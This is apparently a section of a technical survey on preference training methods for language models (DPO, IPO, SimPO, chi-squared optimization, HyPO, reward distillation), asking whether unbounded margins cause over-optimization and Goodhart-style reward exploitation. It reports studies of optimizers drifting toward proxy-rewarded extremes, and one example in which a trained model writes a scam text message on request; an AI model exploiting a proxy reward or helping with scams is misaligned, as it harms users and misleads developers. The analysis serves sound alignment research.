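*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory behind the practice. It covers the case where a model has more features than training examples and the labels are partly random. The training data are then separable, but no set of weights can fit all new data. A large language model trained on one label per pair is in roughly this situation.

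If training never stops, the loss on new examples goes to infinity, because the growing weights keep enlarging the model's mistakes. With a well-chosen stopping time, as the dataset grows, the loss on new examples approaches the lowest achievable value and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

The proof uses an inequality that holds for gradient descent from zero with a small enough step size η:

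$$\frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} + L(w_t) \;\le\; L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}$$

Here *L* is the training loss, *w_t* is the weights after *t* steps, and *u* is any fixed set of weights. While the training loss is still above that of *u*, the inequality implies that *w_t* is no further from *u* than *u* is from zero, so *w_t* is at most twice as long as *u*. If *u* is the true set of weights, training can't greatly overshoot their length before it fits the training labels better than they do.

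Wu and colleagues stop training at about that point. Nobody knows the true weights, so their theorem gives a guarantee for an ideally tuned stopping time but no procedure that developers can follow. Developers could instead use agreement rates among judges to estimate a rough stopping point. If 84% of judges prefer the winner of each pair, even a perfect model of their preferences would have an average loss of about 0.45. A training loss well below that would mean the model had begun to fit noise in individual labels.

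Stopping early also improves how a model orders new examples, and that ordering doesn't depend on the length of the weights. For a class of these problems, any model that fits every training label has an error rate that exceeds the best possible one by at least a constant divided by the square root of log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples. Halving that bound requires raising *n* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. A model stopped at the right time needs far fewer examples to get equally close to the best possible error rate. This is some evidence that late training does more than rescale a good solution.

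Stopping after *t* steps also resembles adding a penalty of strength 1/(η*t*) on the squared length of the weights. The two solutions differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other. In fine-tuning, the weights in this theory represent the change from the starting model, so early stopping acts like a penalty on distance from the reference model. Ordinary weight decay penalizes distance from zero instead.

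The theory assumes plain gradient descent, a linear model, normally distributed features and noisy labels. For problems in which all data can be perfectly separated, the earlier results that Wu and colleagues review don't imply any benefit from early stopping. The theory therefore gives developers less reason to stop early on mathematics pairs with reliable labels than on pairs judged by taste.

### Stopping a reward maximizer

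Early stopping can also help a system that does maximize a reward. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by training agents in small simulated decision problems on a proxy, a reward that only partly matches the true one. In 19.3% of their experiments, increasing the optimization pressure first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

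They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward corresponds to a direction in space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward until it meets a face of the solid, then along the faces to a corner. Each time the path bends, it may start to lead away from the true reward.

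Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive a stopping rule that is proven to avoid the decline. A step raises the true reward if its direction is less than 90 degrees from that of the true reward. If the proxy is at most 30 degrees off, any step less than 60 degrees from the proxy therefore raises the true reward too. At 60 degrees, each unit of movement gains half as much proxy reward as a step straight along the proxy would, so a falling rate of gain is a warning to stop.

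Such a rule requires a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, which developers rarely know for human preferences. Stopping early also couldn't have raised the true reward in the 80.7% of experiments without a decline, and might have lowered it. Still, a maximizer's progress toward a bad corner can begin with real improvement, and stopping partway can preserve it. Arbital's list of possible solutions to edge instantiation includes limiting an agent's optimization, and early stopping is a crude way to do that.

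### One stopping time for many pairs

A training run has one stopping time, but its preference pairs may need different ones. *Robust preference optimization through reward model distillation* bases this objection on its bag-of-words model. The two small examples from that model show the conflict. Suppose we train one copy of the model to prefer "a b" to "c b" and another to prefer "a b" to "c d", with the same learning rate and a beta of 0.1. When the probability of "a b" peaks at 0.165 in the first copy, it is about 0.17 in the second and still rising toward its limit of 0.25. By the time it reaches 0.24 in the second copy, it has dropped to 0.09 in the first, below its starting value of 0.11.

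The fading gradient doesn't resolve this conflict, because the conflict occurs entirely at DPO margins below 0.8, where the gradient weight is still above 0.3. A better remedy is to remove pairs with very similar answers before training, as Razin and colleagues did in their safety experiment. Early stopping then involves less of a trade-off, although filtering requires a good measure of similarity.

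### Choosing a score to watch

Developers can also stop training when a validation score gets worse. This works only if the score tracks quality, and the obvious scores don't track it reliably. Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the implicit reward's accuracy, meaning how often it ordered pairs correctly. They found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, neither accuracy nor loss predicted the win rate.

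Validation loss can also suggest stopping too soon. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on written demonstrations for 16 epochs. The validation loss began to rise after the first epoch, but further training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. This was supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, but the problem is the same because the loss measures how well a model predicts particular texts, while people judge the texts it writes.

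Judging newly generated answers avoids this problem but costs more, and it can detect only the failures that the judge looks for. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval mostly measure helpfulness, and Tunstall and colleagues state that they didn't consider safety. In one of their examples, the final Zephyr model writes a scam text message on request and adds a disclaimer. If a model started refusing harmful requests less often, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct did in Razin and colleagues' experiment, its helpfulness scores might not fall at all.

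### Repeated rounds restart the pressure

In iterative DPO, the trained model from one round becomes the reference model for the next, which resets every margin to 0 and every gradient weight to 0.5. If every round used the same pair, three rounds of 152 time units in the single-pair model would each add 5 to the margin, for a total of 15 relative to the original reference. One continuous run of the same total length would reach a margin of only about 6.1.

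The exact solution of the penalized objective gives a similar result. If each round reaches its optimum with the same reward *r*, the policy after *k* rounds is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Three rounds at a beta of 0.1 are equivalent to one round at a beta of 0.033. A loss with a target margin does not prevent this, because each round resets the target relative to a reference model that has already moved.

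Developers usually generate new answers for each round, so each round trains on different pairs. A shared trait such as length could still build up from round to round. Fu and Xue ran three rounds on a dialogue dataset. After each round, they used a separate reward model to score new answers and create the next set of pairs, and they swapped a fraction of the labels to simulate errors. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the supervised model's.

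| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With no swapped labels, the model was still improving in the third round, so renewed pressure alone did no harm over three rounds. With 10% of labels swapped, the win rate fell by 1.8 points between the second and third rounds, which is close to the sampling error for 1,000 test prompts. On prompts from a different dataset, however, it fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

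The margin between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers doesn't explain these differences in quality. According to Fu and Xue, the margin widened both with no swapped labels, where quality rose, and with 10% swapped, where quality eventually fell. With 50% or 70% swapped, both the margin and quality fell. Wrong labels that carry over from round to round are a better explanation. The evidence comes from one model with 3 billion parameters, and three rounds may be too few for slower damage to appear.

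Fu and Xue's remedy is to build each new reference model from a weighted average of all the earlier policies. With 10% of the labels swapped, this raised the third-round win rate to 68.4%, while the reward gap grew faster than under ordinary iterative DPO. The two methods measure rewards against different reference models, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but here a quickly growing gap accompanied better answers.

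### A habit outside the objective

Neither the logistic loss nor, at least for small models, the cost of training forces developers to stop after one epoch or three. Tunstall and colleagues report that each of their experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. A more patient developer, or one who mistakenly believed that a lower loss means a better model, could easily train for a hundred epochs. Someone who thinks unbounded margins resemble edge instantiation can fairly object that a limit people impose by habit doesn't make the objective any safer.

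Developers may also keep training for one epoch as their datasets grow, even though the number of updates grows too. With 32 pairs per update, one epoch takes 2,000 updates on 64,000 pairs but about 31,000 on a million. A single pass would still protect against fitting individual labels, since each pair would be new, but it wouldn't limit how far the model moves from its reference.

The objection is less damaging than it would be for the cauldron agent. That agent chooses its own actions, so its objective determines when it stops. In preference training, the developer's program ends training, and the margins stop widening at that point. The loss affects when training ends only if developers base the stopping rule on it, for instance by training until the loss stops falling.

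## Whether losses with a bounded margin remove the failures

A bounded-margin loss limits the margin through the objective itself, unlike early stopping. If the unbounded margin causes the bad outputs, such a loss should remove them. But the argument's fifth premise implies that the failures will return in another form, as the flood did in the cauldron example each time the designers patched the agent's utility function.

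Some failures remain when the margin is bounded. Models trained with IPO still over-optimized, though less than models trained with DPO, and probability still moved from "No" to "Yes". But a failure can remain for reasons unrelated to edge instantiation.

### Telling a wrong cause from a resistant objective

If failures persist under a loss with a bounded margin, either the optimization found a way around the bound or the unbounded margin was never the cause. These explanations lead to different predictions. In the first case, which resembles the cauldron agent building helpers, the failure should change form, and the new outcome should score higher on the patched objective than the outcome people wanted. Optimizing that objective further should make the outcome worse.

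If bounding the margin addresses the wrong cause, the failure should persist in much the same form, and the bad outcome need not score higher than a good one. Fixing the real cause should also remove the failure, even if the margin stays unbounded.

A good experiment varies the bound on the margin separately from the suspected cause of the failures. Researchers could train models with DPO and with IPO, on data with and without pairs whose two responses are nearly identical. If removing those pairs helps under both losses, and the bound doesn't help on either dataset, the pairs caused the failures. The bound also has to be tight enough to affect training, and IPO's target in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments was probably too loose.

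### Target margins that only shift the curve

Some losses with a "target margin" don't bound the margin at all. Simple preference optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. SimPO needs no reference model. An answer's reward is beta times its average log-probability per token, so a long answer gains nothing from having more tokens to sum over. The constant γ is the target margin.

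Subtracting γ shifts the logistic curve to the right without flattening it. The upward push on a margin *m* is σ(γ − m), which is positive for every finite margin. The table compares this with losses whose upward push stops at a target margin. A negative number means the loss pushes the margin back down.

| Margin | Logistic | Logistic shifted by 2 | Hinge, target 2 | Squared, target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
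| 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.047 | 0 | −6 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0003 | 0 | −16 |

At a margin of 5, the gradient of the shifted loss is about seven times as large as that of the ordinary one. If the pressure to keep widening the margin without limit were the main source of harm, a larger γ should therefore increase the harm. An experiment to test this would have to vary γ alone, which a comparison of SimPO with DPO doesn't do because the two methods also define the reward differently.

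The same reasoning covers many adaptive margins. Any loss of the form −log σ(s·m − γ) is non-saturating as long as *s* is positive and both *s* and γ are fixed for a given pair. *Direct preference optimization with an offset*, by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), gives each pair its own γ. Mohri and Zhong (2026) propose requiring a smaller gap between near-synonyms, which would also change only γ if developers used it in a logistic loss. Another 2026 proposal, to divide the margin by an estimate of its uncertainty, changes *s*.

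A normalized margin is an exception to the rule only if the divisor grows with the margin. If developers divided every margin by the current average margin, doubling all the margins would leave the loss unchanged. That would remove the reward for scaling them up, but it wouldn't limit their scale.

### Keeping the preferred answer likely

Another group of remedies acts on the probability of the preferred answer. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in their 2024 paper on the Smaug models, subtracts a penalty from the log-ratio margin *h* when that probability falls below its value under the reference model:

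$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[h-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

DPO-Positive discourages solutions in which both the preferred and the rejected answer become improbable. It doesn't bound the margin, because the rejected answer's probability can still keep falling toward zero. If DPO-Positive removed a failure, we could infer that an unbounded margin wasn't sufficient to cause it.

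The penalty can also prevent useful learning. *The Importance of Online Data*, by Yuda Song and colleagues, describes a model that scores three answers by a linear function of their features. The second answer's features lie halfway between those of the other two, and the data compare only the first two answers. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the first answer the best.) The model correctly ranks the third answer highest. With a uniform reference model and a beta of 1, the optimal policy gives the third answer 98.9% of the time and the second, which nearly always won its comparisons, only 1.1%.

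DPO-Positive would resist this fall from 33% to 1.1%, even though the fall improves the policy. Song and colleagues also simulated DPO with 100 answers and comparisons among only 50 of them. The preferred answers became less likely, while the best answer, which was not in the data, became more likely. The same kind of extrapolation led the bag-of-words model to write "a a", so it helps only if the features track quality.

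Developers can instead add an ordinary supervised term, which rewards the model for giving certain answers a high probability. If the term covers only preferred answers, the margin can still grow without limit. *Robust preference optimization through reward model distillation* analyses a version called pessimistic DPO, which adds γ times the *forward* KL divergence to the DPO loss. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it penalizes a policy for making any of them rare. If both answers in a pair came from the reference model, the penalty protects the rejected answer too, and the best DPO margin becomes

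$$m = \log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\gamma}-1\right)$$

With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.001, this is 4.6. The derivation applies the penalty only to answers in the data and treats their probabilities as freely adjustable.

Pessimistic DPO takes its name from pessimism in reinforcement learning, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function consistent with the data. Once a margin is large, increasing it further barely lowers the DPO loss, so many policies with finite margins fit the data almost as well as those with margins near infinity. Pessimistic DPO selects one of these finite-margin policies that is close to the reference model.

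### A stronger penalty on distance

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), adds a second measure of distance that grows much faster when an answer becomes far more probable than it was. If *z* is the answer's probability divided by its reference probability, DPO's implicit reward is β log *z*, and χPO's is β(*z* + log *z*). The loss is otherwise DPO's, except that it clips the margin at twice the largest possible true reward:

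$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta(z_w+\log z_w)-\beta(z_l+\log z_l)\big]\Big)$$

Without the clip, the loss would still be non-saturating, because log *z_l* falls without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. The loss is flat beyond the clip, just as the hinge loss is flat beyond its target margin.

The new term also removes an ambiguity that the logistic, squared and hinge losses share. The table shows the quantity that each loss multiplies by beta for the four earlier policies with a log-ratio margin of 1.39, where both answers had a reference probability of 10%. It uses λ = 5 for DPO-Positive and no clipping for χPO.

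| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | DPO | DPO-Positive | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4.39 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.27 | 1.99 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 1.39 | −26.2 | 1.39 |

Higher numbers mean a lower loss, so both alternatives favour policies that keep the preferred answer likely.

χPO also changes what a large reward does to a rare answer. An earlier example had ordinary answers with a reward of 0 and a bizarre answer with a reference probability of one in a million. With beta at 1, the optimal policies give the bizarre answer these probabilities:

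| Reward of the bizarre answer | KL penalty alone | KL and chi-squared penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.0004% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.0009% |
| 15 | 77% | 0.0013% |

Under the KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward, but under the combined penalty it grows roughly in proportion. An overrated answer can therefore do far less damage, even if nobody corrects its reward.

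Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four answers. Answer A has a probability of 50% under the reference model and a true reward of 0.5. For a dataset of ten comparisons, their construction gives B and C probabilities of 5% each and D a probability of 40%. B has a true reward of 1, while C and D have a true reward of 0. The learner is given the information that either B or C is the good answer, but a small dataset may well contain neither, so the learner could choose C by mistake.

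With beta at 0.1, DPO would then choose C 94% of the time, and the average true reward would fall from 0.30 to 0.03. χPO would choose C 26% of the time and A 72%, for an average of 0.36. The failure comes from a gap in the data. It does not require an infinite margin, because all the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A supervised term doesn't help here. The policy that favours B and the policy that favours C are mirror images, and the reference model gives B and C equal probability, so the term has the same value for both policies. This is part of the paper's argument that adding a supervised term to DPO is not enough in general. A larger beta helps, since DPO would reach 0.33 at a beta of 1. The paper's stronger claim is that on large datasets, DPO improves much more slowly than χPO even with the best choice of beta.

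Huang and colleagues also trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred each method's summary to a baseline summary.

| Beta | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

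At the smaller beta, DPO collapsed and χPO did not, which is evidence against the premise that failures persist after patches. But the same beta keeps χPO much closer to the reference model, so the two methods were not equally constrained. Their best results differ by less than the standard error, and χPO also got worse by the fourth epoch at the larger beta. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clipping the margin, so the penalty on distance from the reference model may be what prevented the collapse. Win rates also can't show whether some subtler extreme replaced the collapse.

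### Capping the rejected side

In text, the preferred answer's probability can't exceed 1, so the margin can grow without limit only if the rejected answer's probability keeps falling. Diffusion models generate an image or a robot's movements by removing noise step by step, and DPO for these models replaces log-probabilities with denoising errors. Training lowers the error on preferred samples and raises it on rejected ones. The error can't go below 0 but has no upper limit, so here too only the rejected samples can make the margin grow without limit.

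Capping how much the rejected sample's error can count would therefore make the whole margin finite. It would also remove the reward for making the model ever worse at denoising rejected samples. Making it worse at this could also damage its handling of similar but acceptable samples, and a loose cap would still allow a lot of this damage.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) needed to stabilize DPO when they used it as a baseline for adapting robot policies in *PrefPI*, which suggests that the plain loss has practical problems. But their main comparison tests stabilized DPO against other methods and leaves out the unstabilized version, so it doesn't measure how much a bound on the rejected side would help.

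### Learning the target margin from a reward model

IPO gives every pair the same target margin, however much better the preferred answer is. If A beats B and B beats C, IPO's solution therefore puts A two target margins above C. Adding a comparison in which A beats C should strengthen the case for A, but it shrinks the gap to 1.33 target margins, because the loss now also penalizes any gap between A and C other than one target margin.

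Fisch and colleagues take the targets from a separate reward model instead. They train the policy to reproduce that model's reward differences:

$$\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2$$

Reward distillation trains the policy to match the reward model's margin between two answers. If the reward model scores them at 3 and 1, the policy's target margin is 2. The target is always finite because a network's outputs are finite. But the reward model itself usually trains with the logistic loss, so the open-ended pressure to widen margins now applies to it instead, and developers still rely on early stopping or regularization to contain that pressure.

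To test the method, the researchers trained an "oracle" reward model on comparisons of summaries and relabelled all the pairs with it, so that its preferences could stand in for the true ones. Where the two summaries differed in length by at least 10%, the oracle preferred the longer one in 61% of cases. The researchers then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. The sets in which the shorter summary usually won therefore had the opposite length bias to the oracle's.

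They compared DPO and IPO with pessimistic DPO and three forms of distillation. The first used a single reward model, the second added the forward KL penalty, and the third used that penalty with an ensemble of five reward models. Each member of the ensemble trained on a subset with a different length bias. For each batch, the policy had to match only the member it already fitted best. All the policies trained for 10,000 updates, or about five passes through the data, and the researchers used a validation set to choose checkpoints and settings.

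Every method improved on the supervised model at every level of bias, according to the oracle. When longer summaries won at most half the time, all three forms of distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO showed no advantage over the distillation methods.

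IPO and pessimistic DPO both have finite optimal margins, so a finite margin can't explain distillation's lead. The size of each target probably matters, since a reward model can give a near-tie a small margin and a clear win a large one. The ensemble also addressed the skewed data directly, since the policy often matched a reward model with the opposite bias when short summaries won most of the comparisons. Correcting a bias by adding a differently biased reward model is a fix for a wrong cause under the test above.

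The experiment is limited as evidence about edge instantiation because skewed labels would mislead even a learner that fitted them perfectly, and because no method collapsed. The reward models and policies all started from the same small version of PaLM 2, so the oracle may share some quirks with the reward models used for distillation. On dialogue data without an added bias, a Gemini model preferred the ensemble method's answers to the supervised model's 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In a direct comparison, single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of the time.

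### An exact minimizer that is far from the reference

A bound on the margin can fail completely to keep a model close to the reference model when the data leave out some possible answers. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen with IPO even given unlimited comparisons and an exact minimizer of the loss. Their proof uses the case described earlier, in which IPO does not constrain the probability of a third answer that the reference model never gives, so a minimizer can be infinitely far from the reference model in KL divergence.

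Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly 0, but tiny probabilities cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the third answer has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and beta is 0.1. One minimizer of the IPO loss gives the third answer 85% of the time and has a KL divergence of about 23, while another with the same loss leaves that answer's probability at 10⁻¹² and has a divergence of 0.65.

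Song and colleagues describe this as a failure of coverage. They prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy. Global coverage means that any policy the method might return gives each answer at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference model. This condition is very demanding because it has to hold even for absurd policies.

Their DPO result also avoids infinite margins. They assume that true rewards are bounded and that the implicit reward is nearly correct for the answers the reference model produces. If the implicit reward is 0.01 too low for each of the two answers and beta is 0.1, both probabilities are about 10% lower than they should be, and the missing probability goes to the third answer.

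By the test above, this suggests that the failure has been attributed to the wrong cause. The bad minimizer scores no higher than the good one, so the failure does not come from getting around IPO's bound. Adding comparisons between the third answer and the other two would determine its probability relative to theirs and remove the failure without changing the loss. However, the theorem shows only that bad minimizers exist, and training may not end at one.

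### What samples from the model itself change

Reinforcement learning can work with weaker coverage because it penalizes the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over answers the trained model generates. If the model starts to produce the third answer, the samples include it and the penalty rises. DPO and IPO compute their losses on a fixed set of texts, where the third answer never appears.

Song and colleagues prove that if a reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's reverse KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, so the coverage condition has to hold only for policies within that limit. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which is loose. But in the example, even a reward model that gave the third answer the highest possible reward and the others the lowest would raise the third answer's probability only to about 0.05%.

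They turned this into a method called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty on freshly generated answers, which need no labels. They tested it on the same kind of summaries:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
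| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Over five epochs, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did.

HyPO leaves the margin unbounded, and its KL penalty doesn't stop the rejected answer from vanishing. A policy can eliminate an answer that has a reference probability of 10% and still have a KL divergence of only 0.11. IPO's bound doesn't prevent the failure when coverage is poor, while HyPO reduces the drift without a bound. We would expect both results if missing coverage were the main cause, although the IPO result is a theorem about possible optima and the HyPO result comes from small models.

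On general chat, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. But HyPO also included a length penalty in that experiment, so this evidence is less clear. Generating answers also slows training, and one epoch took 18 hours instead of 3.

Labelling the new samples goes further than penalizing them, because judges can then correct whatever the model has started to do. But labelling can also create open-ended pressure. Rho and colleagues tried to steer robots toward behaviour their initial policies almost never produced. In each round, a user picks the best of the robot's latest attempts. The method trains one branch of the policy on the chosen attempts and another on all successful attempts, then amplifies the difference between the branches.

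In one task, users preferred the robot to lift an object higher on its way to a plate. Over three rounds and 150 labelled attempts, the maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. Success rates mostly stayed above 90% on the real robot, but aggressive steering lowered them by 20% to 30% in simulation.

In PrefPI, the robot's lifts exaggerate a preferred trait well beyond the original data, as we would expect from edge instantiation, although the users wanted this exaggeration. PrefPI doesn't minimize a logistic loss over preference pairs. The pressure to exaggerate comes from its selection rule, since some attempts in every batch are higher than the rest. If judges always favour a little more of a trait, repeated comparisons can keep pushing the model towards more of it, even when each round's loss has a bounded margin.

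## Reward models optimized by a separate process

The argument's fourth premise, that extremes occur because they score high on a preference over outcomes, fits DPO poorly. It is more plausible when developers train a separate reward model and then use another procedure to find answers with high scores. The reward model still ranks texts rather than states of the world, but the procedure can now select a strange answer because of its score.

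### Where the search takes place

In reinforcement learning against a reward model, the developer trains the reward model first and then freezes it. The language model writes new answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated language model writes the next batch, so with each round the answers can drift further from the preference data, toward whatever the reward model scores higher.

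Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. The language model itself is unchanged. This is a very simple search, of the rank-and-pick kind that Arbital warns about.

Offline DPO has no separate stage that optimizes a policy against a reward model, because it trains on a fixed set of answers. An answer outside that set may gain probability through shared parameters, which also raises its implicit reward, but DPO never computes or uses that reward.

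Some experiments suggest that this difference matters. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show that SimPO is closely related to reinforcement learning that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. SimPO works well offline, even though it has a non-saturating loss and no reference model. But when they ran this form of reinforcement learning on a summarization task with Pythia 2.8B, every variant over-optimized and none beat the supervised starting model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty was stable at a learning rate 20 times higher than the lowest they tried without one. However, they ran each configuration only once, and their 1B and 6.9B models were stable at a low learning rate even without the penalty.

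### Inflated rewards and wrongly ordered rewards

A reward model can mislead the search because its rewards are too large or because it puts answers in the wrong order. Diverging margins directly cause only the inflated scale, which matters because of the KL penalty. If every reward doubles, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[2r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

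The factor of 2 in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving beta. Suppose a developer tunes beta for a reward model with a typical margin of 2, then trains the reward model further until the typical margin is 4. If beta stays the same, the penalty is half as strong relative to the rewards.

For example, suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 70% of the time, a good one 29% and a strange one 1%. The reward model scores them at 0, 1 and 2, although people would rank the strange answer last. The optimal policies are as follows:

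| Rewards (ordinary, good, strange) | Beta | Ordinary | Good | Strange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0.05% |

Developers can correct the scale by normalizing the rewards, for instance by dividing them by their standard deviation. Çağatan and Akgün mention normalization as part of the usual procedure. Developers can also retune beta. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) suggests using automated or human evaluations to find a large enough penalty, and offers a way to try different penalty strengths without retraining.

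Neither remedy changes the order of the answers. When beta is 0.1 and the strange answer scores 2, the policy gives that answer 99.9% of the time. If the strange answer scores −1 instead, the policy gives the good answer 99.99% of the time. A strong penalty limits the harm from the wrong score, while correcting the score makes a weak penalty safe in this example.

Best-of-n sampling separates the two faults because it has no beta and uses only the order of the scores. A sample of 100 answers includes the strange one 63% of the time, and best-of-n then selects it whether the scores are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 100 and 200. If best-of-n with a single reward model picks bad answers, the size of the rewards can't be the direct cause. But long training might have damaged the order while widening the margins, for example by fitting mislabelled pairs.

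There is good evidence that reward models misjudge unusual inputs. *reWordBench* (2025) tested leading reward models on inputs rewritten in ways that should preserve the meaning or the correct ranking, and the models' performance dropped substantially. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, even to changes quite unlike paraphrasing. Dividing all its scores by a constant could not have produced that improvement in consistency. According to a judge model, the more robust reward model also led to better answers than a standard one.

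### Whether reward models stay underfitted

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that underfitting makes reinforcement learning more robust than DPO in practice. Even with one-sided labels, a separate reward model ends up with finite rewards, so the KL penalty still has some effect when the policy trains against them. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model. They note that regularizing reward models was important in earlier work, but they don't measure how large the rewards become.

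Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured two quantities that determine the margin. A reward model's score is the inner product of the hidden embedding *h*, also called the hidden state, and the weights *W* of the final layer. The margin is therefore

$$m = \|W\|\;\|h_w - h_l\|\,\cos\psi$$

where ψ is the angle between *W* and the difference between the two hidden states. They trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters for one epoch on 51,200 pairs. The length of *W* began near 1 and was still within about 2% of 1 at the end. The distance between the hidden states grew throughout the epoch, and for some pairs it became much larger than for most.

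Here the features moved, whereas in the linear theory the final weights *W* grow. The gradient on *W* is proportional to σ(−m) times the distance between the hidden states. That distance is small early in training, and σ(−m) is small later, so *W* changes little.

These measurements support only half of the argument about underfitting. The rewards were finite, but probably more because training stopped after one epoch than because of any inability to fit the data, since the hidden states were still moving apart at that point. Finite rewards can also be far larger than the judges' agreement justifies.

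Hong and colleagues attribute over-optimization to the widening spread of hidden-state lengths. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to measure how well reward models agreed with ArmoRM, an existing reward model that stood in for human judges. With the logistic loss, τ was 0.705 on new prompts but 0.587 when the answers also came from language models that had supplied none of the training answers. This drop is the ranking fault, and it occurred while margins were growing, but that doesn't prove the growth caused it.

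Comparing losses gives a more direct test. A loss that pushed the preferred and rejected rewards even further apart lowered accuracy. A hinge loss, which stops widening the margin once it reaches a target, sometimes beat the logistic loss on answers from unfamiliar models. A third loss divided each margin by the overall size of the pair's two rewards, which prevents the result from exceeding √2. It did worse than the logistic loss in every test. Too much pressure to widen margins therefore seems harmful, but bounding the margin didn't reliably help.

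Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, performed best in all four of their test settings. It penalizes the square of the average reward in a batch. They describe this as a restraint on extreme rewards, with a gradient proportional to each answer's own reward. But the gradient of the printed formula is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every answer. A pair with rewards of 50 and −50 has an average of 0, so it incurs no penalty. Unless their code differs from the formula, the method centres the rewards without capping the margin, so a cap can't explain its benefits.

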